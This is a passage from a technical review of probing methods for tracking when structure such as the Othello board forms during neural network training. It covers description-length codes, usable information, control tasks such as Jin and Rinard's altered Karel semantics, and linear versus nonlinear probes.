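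$$L=t_1\log_2 K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the probe's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples, $x$ the activations and $y$ the labels.

Here is an invented example with 800 yes-no labels and two checkpoints.

| Labels sent | Examples the probe has seen | Bits per label, early checkpoint | Bits per label, later checkpoint |
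|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 101–200 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 201–400 | 200 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| 401–800 | 400 | 0.30 | 0.15 |

The description length is $100+90+140+120=450$ bits at the early checkpoint and $100+30+40+60=230$ bits at the later one. Probes trained on all 800 examples might reach the same accuracy at both checkpoints, which would make an ordinary accuracy curve flat. The description length still roughly halves because the probe can learn the rule from fewer examples with the later activations.

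Voita and Titov tested the method on ELMo, a recurrent language model, and on a copy in which they replaced every layer above the word vectors with random matrices. The word vectors stayed trained, so this copy is not the same as a network at step 0. For parts of speech at the first layer, accuracy was 97.8% with the trained model and 95.7% with the random one, while the online code took 192,000 and 294,000 bits. The trained model therefore made about half as many errors but needed only about 35% fewer bits. Some of the apparent advantage of description length comes from reporting accuracy instead of error rate.

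The advantage of description length is clearer where accuracy gives the wrong order. In a control task that gave each word a random tag, probes on the word vectors were 96.3% accurate, compared with 93.7% for the real tags. Yet the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode, and the real tags took 173,000. Changing the random seed also reversed the order of the two upper layers by accuracy, but not by description length.

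Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, whose length directly includes the information in the probe's weights. It usually agreed with the online code, but not at the second layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing. There the variational code was slightly longer for the trained model than for the random one (56,800 against 54,300 bits), while the online code was shorter for the trained model (55,000 against 65,000).

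Müller-Eberstein and colleagues applied the variational code to training checkpoints and expressed each codelength as a percentage of the bits needed at step 0. *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* (2020) applied the online code to models trained on different amounts of text. On many tasks, the codelength began to fall only once the models were trained on enough text.

Codelengths are comparable only when the number of labels is the same. Suppose that a probe needs 400 bits to learn the rule at an early checkpoint and 100 bits at a later one, and then needs 0.05 bits per label at both. With 1,000 labels, the averages are 0.45 and 0.15 bits per label, a threefold difference. With 100,000 labels, they are 0.054 and 0.051, and the curve is nearly flat again because the bits needed to learn to compute the board are averaged over many more labels.

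The learning curves behind the total are therefore worth plotting. Each checkpoint's curve shows held-out accuracy against the number of games used to train the probe, from perhaps 100 to 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. If the network is making the board easier to read, the curves for different checkpoints will separate at small training sizes even where they meet at large ones. Zhang and Bowman's test with 1% of the labelled sentences separated trained from untrained networks in the same way.

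The extra computation is modest. Voita and Titov's first block is 0.1% of the data, and each later block roughly doubles the amount sent so far, until the last one completes the dataset. This takes ten probes, whose training sets add up to about the size of the full dataset. The same ten probes can provide both the online code and the learning curve.

### The argument for the strongest probe

Pimentel and colleagues reject the premise that a good probe should be simple. They define probing as estimating the mutual information between a label $T$ and a representation $R$,

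$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute $H(T\mid R)$ directly, but a probe's average cost per label on new data can't be lower in expectation. Subtracting that cost from $H(T)$ therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and the better the probe, the tighter the bound. On this definition a weak probe only makes the estimate worse. Pimentel and colleagues see "no difference" between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the structure.

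The same paper contains the argument that defeats this approach for dating. If every input gets a distinct representation, one can in principle recover the input from the representation, so the two carry equal information about any label. Processing can't add information about the input. For a sequence of moves $x$, activations $h_t(x)$ at checkpoint $t$ and a board $Y$, it follows that

$$I(Y;h_t(x))=I(Y;x)\quad\text{for every } t$$

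and this includes step 0. Even an untrained network's attention weights are not exactly equal, so in exact arithmetic a faint trace of the order of the moves remains. A perfect probe would use that trace and score 100% throughout training. Finite precision and narrow layers can break the assumption, and then the network can lose information. Neither gives it a way to add any.

Pimentel and colleagues accept this consequence. They conclude that perfect probes would give insight into language but not into the representation, and they recommend that future work study how easily a probe can extract the information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) follows up by proposing to define ease of extraction by the complexity of the task instead of the complexity of the probe.

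Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction between a representation that encodes structure and a probe that has learned the task, which Pimentel and colleagues dismissed. They also find that choosing probes by their advantage over a control task is nearly equivalent in theory to choosing them by Pimentel and colleagues' information gain, and that the two methods give similar results in practice. The two sides therefore disagree less about which probe to choose than about what its score means. Mutual information doesn't change when a network reorganises information it already has, so a study of checkpoints needs a score that can change when this happens.

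### Information for a limited reader

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a middle position. They fix a family $\mathcal V$ of predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest expected cost that any member can achieve:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log f[X](Y)\right]$$

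The usable information is the reduction in cost from seeing $X$,

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)$$

where $\varnothing$ means that the predictor sees nothing. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. For a smaller family, processing can increase it. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It carries as much information as the plain text for a reader with unlimited computing power, but almost none for a normal reader until someone decrypts it.

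In the earlier example with $a$ and $b$, the mutual information about the disc's colour is one bit both before and after the network combines the two facts. The usable information for probes with two hidden ReLU units is also one bit at both times, but for linear probes it rises from zero to one bit. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to look for the best probe still applies within each family of probes, but the family is now part of what the researcher claims to have measured.

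The definition also accounts for the amount of data available. Xu and colleagues bound the gap between the estimate and the true value by a term for the richness of the probe family plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. A richer family needs more examples to give an equally precise estimate. A nonlinear probe trained on too few examples can therefore appear to find less usable information than a linear one, even though its family contains every linear probe.

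In *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training*, Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2020) applied a similar measure throughout training, using a small neural network as the probe. They split the ten image classes of the CIFAR-10 dataset into even-numbered and odd-numbered groups and trained a classifier to predict only which group an image belonged to. Usable information about the exact class rose early in training, although the task didn't require it, then fell from around epoch 100. A researcher who recorded only when this information appeared would have missed that the network had largely discarded it by the end of training.

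The definition does not determine which family to use, and different choices can give different dates for when structure forms. Kleinman and colleagues suggest matching the probe to the network's later layers, which consist of weighted sums and simple nonlinearities. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compares a trained linear probe with the model's own readout, which needs no fitting. The paper examines how a model responds to text from its training data. It calls what the probe recovers "decodable" information and what the readout expresses "used" information, and measures how training changes each. The readout is a natural choice for studying the final prediction, but it may miss information that later layers still have to process.

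### Recent practice

Few recent papers on the dispute argue for the strongest probe. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the sensitivity of probe accuracy to capacity, data size and other settings as a reason for turning to information-theoretic measures. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adopts Xu and colleagues' definition of usable information and points out that when a label is stored in a highly nonlinear form, total information can be high while usable information is low. Barez and colleagues distinguish properties "computable from" a representation from those "encoded in" it, and recommend simple probes unless there is a good reason to use a more complex one.

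The older remedies are still in use, but they can't replace one another. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) sorts them by the problem each addresses, and separates memorising by the probe from the effort a probe needs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty as one of attribution, since the probe learns during the test. Ruling out memorising therefore doesn't show that the network, rather than the probe, computed the board.

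This is hardest to show for states that a model has to compute. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tried several ways of probing for values that a program produces but the prompt doesn't state. Most failed to beat their baseline on cases where the model's answer was wrong, although small numbers of errors limited some of the tests. The paper concludes that a suitable target must be absent from the prompt's text, have checkable consequences in the model's behaviour, and be produced internally by the model. The Othello board meets the first two conditions, because no token states it and the legal moves depend on it. The researcher is trying to find out whether it also meets the third at a given checkpoint.

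## What do control tasks add, and how is one built for a world state?

A researcher can find out how much of a score comes from the probe itself by training the same kind of probe on the same activations, but with labels that the network had no reason to learn. If the probe learns those labels too, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019) named this method in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and built the first control tasks for English grammar.

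### Random tags for words

Hewitt and Liang's main example is part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. For the control task, they drew one random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with the same frequencies as the real tags. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so if "run" draws the adjective tag, it counts as an adjective everywhere. No fact about English predicts these tags, so a probe can get them right only by identifying the word from the activation and memorising its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training set, plus lucky guesses on the rest.

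Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$S=A_{\text{real}}-A_{\text{control}}$$

The probes below were trained on first-layer ELMo activations from about 40,000 sentences. All figures are percentages. A rank-10 linear probe reduces the activation to ten numbers before it scores the tags.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
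| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real tags. But the large nonlinear probe can memorise arbitrary tags for most words, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Dropout, a popular way to restrain probes by zeroing random inputs during training, made its selectivity slightly worse (4.1). Small hidden layers, fewer training sentences and penalties on large weights all improved selectivity, though only at some settings. Voita and Titov proposed description length partly to avoid this search for settings.

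A high control score shows that the probe could have memorised the real tags, but doesn't show that it did. The control task also tests for only one shortcut, looking up a label for each word. With a board, the greater worry is that the probe replays the game itself. The control task would miss this, because replaying the game doesn't help predict random labels.

### Words recur but long games don't

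To copy the recipe for Othello, one needs a counterpart to the word. A square's colour depends on all the moves so far, so the natural choice is the whole history. Each sequence of moves would get a random board, and the same sequence would always get the same one. The trouble is that Othello has 24,571,284 legal sequences of ten moves. If all were equally likely, 100,000 training games would contain the first ten moves of only 0.4% of test games. By move twelve there are 1.9 billion sequences and the share is about 0.005%. (Some sequences are likelier than others, so the true shares are higher, but still small.)

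Let $r$ be the share of test histories that occur in training and $c$ the accuracy of guessing. The ceiling on control accuracy is then

$$r+(1-r)\,c$$

With three equally common labels, no probe, however powerful, can exceed 33.6% accuracy on the control task for held-out games at move ten. Selectivity is therefore just the accuracy on the real task minus this guessing rate. A giant probe that extracted the list of moves and replayed every game perfectly would have a selectivity of 66 points, the highest possible, even though a control task is supposed to expose this kind of probe.

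Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran into a version of this problem in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, where they fitted real and control probes for 12 tasks at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Some of the probes estimate how common a pair or triple of tokens is, and the matching control gives each pair or triple a random value. If the pairs or triples in the test text don't also occur in the training text, a probe can't predict their control values. Probes are scored by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Selectivity, the real score minus the control score, was above 1 on some tasks. Since the real $R^2$ can't exceed 1, the control probe must have scored below zero on those tasks, which made selectivity larger than the real score.

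The same thing happens whenever each test item is its own type. The control in *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigns each benchmark question a random answer from A to D. If every question occurs once, nothing learned from the training questions helps with the held-out ones, so the control score will be close to 25% for a probe of any size.

### Labels that attach to moves, turns or other games

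If each of the 60 squares gets a random label, the labels do recur, because every position whose latest move was C4 gets C4's label. But this task is too easy. Even an untrained network preserves information about the latest move, and a linear probe can learn any labels for just 60 moves. A probe that can only look up one move would therefore have a control score near 100% and selectivity near zero or below.

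Assigning arbitrary labels to the last two moves would be more useful. There are at most 3,540 ordered pairs, so most would recur often in 100,000 games. That is still far too many pairs for a linear probe to fit arbitrary labels, though a nonlinear probe might. This control would measure how well a probe memorises combinations of moves, but not whether it can apply the rules of Othello.

Control labels can also be tied to positions in the sequence. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) studies probes that predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives every state at the same position the same random label. A probe can learn these labels only by recovering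 the position, so the gap between its scores on the real and random labels shows what it decodes beyond position. A second control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which tests whether the probe can distinguish helpful from unhelpful states at that position. All 50 probes at the layers studied beat this second control. Board probes need a similar check, since the turn number alone predicts a good deal about which squares are full.

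*Refit the Probe* (2026) applies shuffling to tasks with a hidden state that changes at every step, such as whether a string has had an odd or even number of ones so far. The control swaps whole sequences of labels between inputs. In Othello, this would pair the moves of one game with the boards of another. At each turn, each square would be empty, black or white as often as before, but the boards would no longer follow from the moves. Across ten shuffles and three models, control accuracy on the odd-even task stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

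Shuffled labels reveal leaks between training and test sets and show how well a probe can do using only base rates and turn numbers. They can't reveal whether a probe works out the board by replaying the game, because shuffling pairs each game's moves with another game's boards, which replaying can't reproduce. The same limit applies to the control used by He and colleagues, in which probes on shuffled labels stayed below 56%.

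### Networks trained on shuffled games

Another control keeps the labels and scrambles the network's training data. The researcher trains a second network with the same architecture on games whose moves are in random order, then probes both networks on normal games. In a shuffled game that fills the board, the best prediction gives every unplayed square an equal chance of being the next move. Tracking which squares are occupied therefore improves the second network's predictions, but tracking colour does not. If the researcher instead shuffles moves across the whole corpus, tracking occupied squares does not help either.

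This control accounts for effects of training that the untrained baseline misses. Training on any data changes the size of activations and can make the network encode positions and recent tokens more clearly. If probe accuracy rises for these reasons, it should also rise in the shuffled network. Saving the shuffled network at the same steps gives a separate baseline for each checkpoint instead of a single number. This requires a second training run, and a rise in the first network alone could still mean only that it preserves the order of moves better.

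Small-scale experiments from 2026 show another limitation of controls. A researcher trained transformers on routes through city streets and probed them for the part of the city. Probe accuracy was 0.51 to 0.55 higher than on an untrained network when the routes were real, but only 0.01 higher when they were shuffled across the corpus. Yet much of the structure was already in the vectors for individual tokens. Neighbouring streets occur together in routes, and shuffling destroys this pattern along with the map, so the control can't distinguish a learned map from learned co-occurrence.

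The same experiments show that intuition can be misleading when choosing control labels. Before training two further networks, the experimenter put predictions for them in a public repository, and both predictions failed. To predict the next step through a maze, a network needs the current cell and the goal but not the starting cell, so the experimenter expected a probe for the starting cell to gain at most 0.10 over the untrained network. It gained 0.15. In logs of web requests, a running count of large responses also looked useless for prediction, but the probe for it gained 0.22 even after a correction for position in the session. A label that becomes readable during training is a poor control, even if it looks irrelevant to the training task.

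### Changing the rules of the game

None of these controls tests whether the probe can replay the game. For that, the alternative labels have to follow from the moves by rules about as hard as the real ones. The variants in *MetaOthello* would do, although the study used them for a different purpose. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move turns over only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. A researcher could take ordinary Othello games, replay them under the NoMidFlip rule to get a second set of boards, and fit a new probe to those boards from the same activations. (Some moves would be illegal under the new rule, but the program can still carry them out.)

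Both rules fill the same squares and change a trapped line of one or two discs in the same way. The two boards will therefore agree on most squares, particularly early in the game, and overall accuracy would hide the difference. The score should cover only the squares where the boards disagree, each of which has a disc that is black under one rule and white under the other. A probe that can only copy the true board gets all of these squares wrong on the altered task, while a probe that can replay the moves has about the same chance of getting them right on both tasks.

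*MetaOthello* includes a similar comparison with DelFlank, a variant in which trapped discs disappear. When a network trained on both games was given sequences legal in both, probes recovered the Othello board with about 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with about 67%. However, the DelFlank probes were trained on ordinary DelFlank games, which look very different from these sequences, and the gap may partly reflect that difference. A proper control would train both probes on the same games.

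### Jin and Rinard's programs

The most thorough use of altered rules is in Jin and Rinard (2023), *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, which uses Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. The grids are eight by eight and contain obstacles and markers. Each program is a list of instructions without loops or conditions. The five possible instructions are move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker, and pick one up.

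Jin and Rinard generated 500,000 random programs of six to ten instructions and ran each on five random grids. Each training example gives the five starting grids and their final grids, followed by the program. The text never shows the robot's state partway through a program. They trained a network with 350 million parameters to predict the next token, then had it write programs for 10,000 new sets of grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of its programs turned all five starting grids into the right final grids.

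Every 4,000 steps, they recorded the activations while the network wrote its programs and averaged them over the layers to get 1,024 numbers per instruction. They also ran the unfinished program to find the robot's actual state. They trained fresh probes, either linear or with one or two hidden layers, to predict the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle. The reported score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies.

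For the first half of training, only about 10% of the network's programs were correct, but the probes' scores were erratic and sometimes high. The programs were repetitive. At one point the network output nine instructions to pick up a marker for every request, and a probe can easily track a robot that never moves. Probe scores then fell to a minimum as the programs became more varied, and rose during the last quarter of training while the share of correct programs increased from 25% to over 90%. Over the second half of training, a linear fit between probe score and the share of correct programs had an $R^2$ of 0.90 for the linear probe, 0.89 for the probe with one hidden layer and 0.82 for the probe with two.

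That link is weaker evidence than it looks. It is based on about nine checkpoints, and two quantities that both rise over the same period will correlate whether or not they are connected. The network also wrote the programs itself, so they changed from one checkpoint to the next, and the probing task changed with them. Collecting activations on one fixed set of programs would have kept the task the same.

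Jin and Rinard were mainly concerned that the activations might hold only the starting grids and a list of the instructions so far, and that the probe might work out the robot's state from these. They call this the syntactic record hypothesis. Giving each state a random label can't test it, because such labels don't follow from the instructions. So they changed what the instructions mean, reran the same programs to get new states, and fitted new probes to the original activations. If the activations held only this record, the new probes should have learned the new meanings just as well.

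They tried two sets of meanings. "Flip" swaps left and right turns. "Adversarial" reassigns the meanings of all five instructions so that, for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward and "move" turns it left. The table gives the end-of-training scores for the current state.

| Probe | True meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
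| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The probes scored higher on the true meanings than on the flipped ones every time. The comparison is even more useful across training. In the repetitive early phase, the probes learned the flipped meanings about as well as the true ones, so the gap was close to zero even where the raw scores were high. It became clearly positive only towards the end. The flip control removed a false early signal from the checkpoint curve, which is the purpose of control tasks in this kind of study.

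The gap also shrinks as the probe gets stronger. For the state two instructions earlier, the probe with two hidden layers scored 85.4 with the true meanings and 83.1 with the adversarial ones. That probe can apparently work out much of the altered state from the activations. Its high score on flipped meanings is less informative, because without obstacles the flipped path mirrors the true one, so the flipped state would be easy to derive from a network that tracked the true state perfectly. The size of the gap therefore doesn't measure how much of the state the network computed.

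The adversarial comparison is also flawed because the adversarial task is harder. The two marker instructions don't change the robot's direction or position under the true meanings, so only three instructions affect what the probe has to predict, whereas all five do under the adversarial meanings. A probe reading a bare record would therefore have more steps to trace and would probably make more mistakes. That would produce a gap even if the syntactic record hypothesis were true. Fitting both probes directly to the starting grids and instructions, without the network, would show how much of the gap comes from the harder task.

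Flipping left and right is a fairer match, but it leaves the final grids in the prompt, and those show where the robot ends up under the true meanings. A record of the prompt would therefore help a probe more with the true states than with the flipped ones. Jin and Rinard ran a test with the final grids blanked out, in which they fed the network the original program instead of letting it write one. The linear probe scored 54.6 with the true meanings and 54.2 with the flipped ones, and the nonlinear probes also scored nearly the same on both. There was still an adversarial gap of 7 to 12.5 points.

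Jin and Rinard point out that the network wasn't trained on prompts like these, so poor tracking there doesn't prove that it tracked nothing in normal use. They also note that the linear probe's small gap over the flipped meanings still grew with the network's accuracy. But the gap for the better-matched control nearly disappeared once the final grids were removed. Their experiment makes it unlikely that the activations hold a neutral record of the text, but leaves open how much of the robot's state the network had computed step by step.

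### Why the control has to be rerun

Hewitt and Liang described a control task as one that only the probe can learn. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its proposed method scored 74.48% on random word tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper explains that activations carry the word's identity, so a random tag attached to a word is easy to learn when the word is easy to read from the activations. A control score therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe.

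Hewitt and Liang's results support this. They ran the same linear probe on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained recurrent network placed on top of ELMo's word vectors. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives control-task accuracies of 75.7% for the untrained network, 71.2% for the first layer and 65.2% for the second. Between the untrained network and the second layer, accuracy on the real tags rose by only 0.3 points while selectivity rose by 10.8, so nearly all of the increase in selectivity came from the control task getting harder.

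Checkpoints can differ in the same way. If $A(t)$ and $C(t)$ are the real and control accuracies at step $t$, then between any two checkpoints

$$\Delta S=\Delta A-\Delta C$$

and a change in $S$ could come from either term. In the following invented example, a researcher dates the onset to the first checkpoint where selectivity reaches 10 points.

| Step | Real | Control | Selectivity | Using the control from step 1,000 | Using the control from step 8,000 |
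|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88 | 84 | 4 | 4 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 88 | 76 | 12 | 4 | 14 |
| 4,000 | 94 | 82 | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| 8,000 | 97 | 74 | 23 | 13 | 23 |

Rerunning the control at every checkpoint puts the onset at step 2,000. Running it only at step 1,000 puts the onset at step 4,000, and running it only at the end puts the onset at step 1,000 or earlier. Only the first method always compares real and control accuracy from the same checkpoint, but its onset can still mislead. Real accuracy didn't change between steps 1,000 and 2,000. Selectivity crossed the threshold because the control labels became harder to learn, perhaps because the network stopped preserving some detail of its input. Between steps 2,000 and 4,000, real accuracy rose by six points while selectivity stayed flat. Plotting $A(t)$ and $C(t)$ as separate curves shows both the fall in control accuracy and the later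 rise in real accuracy.

In practice, control scores change by varying amounts over training. Wang and colleagues found little change in theirs, and on two grammar tasks the control score was higher than the real task's score throughout. If the control task uses altered rules, its score may well rise, because a network that computes the true board also gives the probe a better starting point for computing the altered one. Selectivity would then understate what the network had learned.

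A control that is rerun at every checkpoint should use the same random labels each time, since a new draw would add variation to the curve. Repeating the control with several fixed sets of labels shows how much the choice of labels matters. The control probe also needs the same settings as the real one. In the study of hidden states from written reasoning, each control probe used the penalty chosen for the matching real probe. If the penalty were tuned separately, the control would measure the capacity of a different probe.

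## Why do linear and nonlinear probes give different onset times?

Linear and nonlinear probes trained on the same checkpoints can give very different onset times for the same structure. The fully trained Othello-GPT shows how much the two probes' results can differ. Li and colleagues trained one copy of it on random games and another on roughly 112,000 championship games. The table gives the lowest percentage of squares that each kind of probe misclassified at any layer when labelling every square as black, white or empty.

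| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship games | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Random games | 20.4 | 1.7 |

These are separate networks, but they can stand in for a training curve. The championship network is partway to competence, and its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time. If onset means 90% accuracy, the nonlinear probe has already reached it at the championship network, while the linear probe never reaches it. Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board appears to be "nonlinear in an essential way".

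Nanda and colleagues showed that this conclusion depended on the labels. On the network trained on random games, their linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly when each disc was labelled "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs". With black and white labels, a linear probe reached only 75.0% and a nonlinear one 98.7%. If the linear probe classified occupancy perfectly, 75.0% overall means it got 54% of the disc colours right, which is close to chance.

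The wrong labels also make the network's later layers seem to add nothing to its representation of the board. From the first layer to the seventh, linear probe accuracy on black and white stays between 74.4% and 75.0%, while accuracy on mine and theirs climbs from 94.8% to a peak of 99.6%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) compared the two sets of labels on a separately trained network and found that a linear probe succeeds even when the network has only one layer.

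### Colour as a product

For a given square, let $m$ be $+1$ if the disc is mine, $-1$ if it is theirs and 0 if the square is empty. Let $p$ be $+1$ when black is about to move and $-1$ when white is. Let $c$ be $+1$ for a black disc, $-1$ for a white one and 0 for none. Then

$$c=m\,p$$

Suppose the activations hold $m$ and $p$ along two separate directions. On occupied squares, a linear probe for colour can only compute $\alpha m+\beta p+b$. If all four combinations of $m$ and $p$ are equally common,

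$$E[cm]=E[p]=0,\qquad E[cp]=E[m]=0,\qquad E[c]=0$$

so the colour is uncorrelated with everything that the probe can add up. The slope of the logistic loss is zero at $\alpha=\beta=b=0$. Because the loss is convex, this point is its minimum, and the trained probe gives black and white 50% each for every disc. (A flat boundary could get three of the four combinations right, but minimising this loss doesn't lead there.) In real games the players rarely have equal numbers of discs, which lifts the probe slightly above chance.

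Within one player's turns, $p$ is constant and a linear probe is perfect. The probe's weights on black's turns, where $c=m$, are the opposite of those on white's turns, where $c=-m$. A probe fitted on black's turns would therefore get nearly every disc wrong on white's, and a score that far below chance strongly suggests that the labels are missing a factor. According to Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Nanda first demonstrated the linear form by training on alternate moves only.

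As with a disc's original colour and its number of flips, two hidden ReLU units per square are enough to solve the pooled problem, because

$$mp=|m+p|-1$$

This holds for empty squares too, where both sides are 0. The "essential" nonlinearity could therefore be a single multiplication.

The explanation requires the network to hold $p$ as well as $m$. Baldwin trained a similar network and found that a linear probe could identify the player to move more than 99% of the time. Because of forced passes, counting moves isn't enough to identify the player. When Baldwin changed the activations along the direction for the player to move, the later layers rebuilt the board with the colours mostly, but not perfectly, adjusted to match. Baldwin's network receives a token for each pass, though, while the original has to infer passes from the moves.

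Passes also make it easy to mislabel discs. If a program labels black discs "mine" on every odd-numbered move, a forced pass makes every disc's label wrong until the next pass.

### How labels move or remove an onset

Suppose $m$ becomes readable at step 5,000, and $p$ is readable from the start because the position vectors supply it. A linear probe for mine and theirs then has its onset at step 5,000, and so does a nonlinear probe for black and white. A linear probe for black and white never has an onset.

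If the network also has to learn $p$, the dates move apart in a different way. Let $q$ be the accuracy with which a probe can read $m$ on occupied squares, and $r$ the accuracy for $p$. If the errors are independent, multiplying the two readings gives the colour with accuracy $a$, where

$$2a-1=(2q-1)(2r-1)$$

With $q=95\%$ and $r=80\%$, the colour is right only 77% of the time. A linear probe for mine versus theirs would pass a 90% threshold while a nonlinear probe that relies on this product is still well below it. This could happen in chess networks that read one character at a time, because moves vary in length, so the position in the text doesn't reveal whose turn it is.

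*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) notes that linear probes on chess networks also succeeded with the labels mine and yours but failed with white and black. Its own measurements use the activations at every period in the game record. In standard notation, the period follows the move number and comes just before White's move, so White is always about to move at these points and the two sets of labels are identical. A linear probe for white and black should work there, although it would fail on activations collected during both players' turns. The choice of tokens, like the choice of labels, can therefore determine whether a linear probe shows an onset at all.

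### What happens between the two onsets

A nonlinear probe can represent any function that a linear probe can, so with the same labels and enough data, its onset should never be later. When its onset is earlier, there are at least three possible explanations for the gap.

Linear and nonlinear probes may give different onset times because the network changes how it stores the board during training. Suppose an early checkpoint stores the number of times each disc has changed colour. The disc's current colour depends on whether that number is odd or even, which a nonlinear probe can compute but a linear probe cannot. Later in training, the network may compute the colour itself and store it along a separate direction, and the linear probe then succeeds too.

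Alternatively, the nonlinear probe may compute the board itself by replaying part of the game. In that case, its onset shows when the moves and their order became easy to recover, and the linear onset is closer to when the network began to compute the board.

The labels may also not match the network's variables. The network might represent the board linearly from the first onset, but label each piece as the current player's or the opponent's, while the researcher trains the probe to predict black or white.

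The researcher can fit linear probes to other labels at the same checkpoints to test whether the model changed how it stores the information or the labels were mismatched. If a linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" has the same onset as the nonlinear probe for colour, the labels were the problem. Mismatched labels alone would keep the original linear curve flat, so a clear rise later in training means that the activations changed. Failing to find better labels is weak evidence of nonlinear storage, because there are always more labels to try.

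A nonlinear probe may succeed earlier than a linear one because the network later changes how it stores the board, or because the probe computes the board itself. To test this, the researcher can take activations from the checkpoint where the nonlinear probe first succeeds and train the same kind of probe to predict boards produced by altered rules, such as the NoMidFlip variant. If it learns the altered boards as well as the real ones, the probe is probably computing the board itself. If it is clearly more accurate on the real boards, that suggests the network has already computed something specific to Othello that a linear probe can't yet decode.

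To distinguish mismatched labels from a probe that computes the board, one can fit separate linear probes for $m$ and $p$ and multiply their outputs. If the product is as accurate as the nonlinear probe, a single multiplication accounts for that probe's advantage. If it is much less accurate, the nonlinear probe is using something else. Li and colleagues found that the nonlinear probe's accuracy rose with the number of hidden units, although two per square would be enough to compute the product if $m$ and $p$ were stored cleanly. Some of the extra units may find noisy or scattered versions of $m$ and $p$.

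Editing the activations separates only some of these cases. Li and colleagues used the nonlinear probe to change the network's representation of the board, and its predicted moves changed to match, even for boards that no legal game can reach. That would be hard to explain if the probe only replayed a record of legal moves. But Nanda and colleagues got equally good results on the same network by adding linear directions for "mine" and "theirs". A successful edit with a nonlinear probe therefore doesn't show that the network stores the board in a nonlinear form.

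### Checkpoint studies that used both

Few studies have fitted both linear and nonlinear probes to the same checkpoints, and none appears to have done so for Othello, chess or mazes. *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (2023) tracked the accuracy of its maze probes throughout training but used only linear probes, as did Billa for arithmetic and sorting.

It isn't always obvious whether a study used a linear or nonlinear probe. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) proves that MASC, a geometric probe from earlier work on how networks memorise their training data, has a decision boundary that is quadratic in the activations. A quadratic rule can include the product $mp$ directly, so onset times from such a probe belong with those from nonlinear probes.

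Jin and Rinard's study of Karel programs comes closest to a direct comparison. The scores of their linear and nonlinear probes were all lowest in the third quarter of training and rose in the last. At this resolution, both kinds of probe give the same timing for the main improvement.

Linear and nonlinear probes would give different onset times if onset were defined by a fixed score. With a threshold of 70, the linear probe has no onset in the last quarter, whereas both nonlinear probes end well above 70. Defining onset relative to each probe's final score would bring the onset times closer together.

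Most of the difference between the probes comes from one of the three properties they had to predict. The end-of-training accuracies below, in per cent, are for the robot's state after three instructions.

| Property | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | 49.8 | 76.7 | 86.8 |
| Position | 64.0 | 80.1 | 80.3 |
| Facing an obstacle | 73.5 | 78.2 | 78.5 |

Direction may be another case of mismatched labels. Number the four directions clockwise from 0 to 3. If $d_0$ is the starting direction and $k$ is the number of right turns minus the number of left turns, then the current direction is

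$$d=(d_0+k)\bmod 4$$

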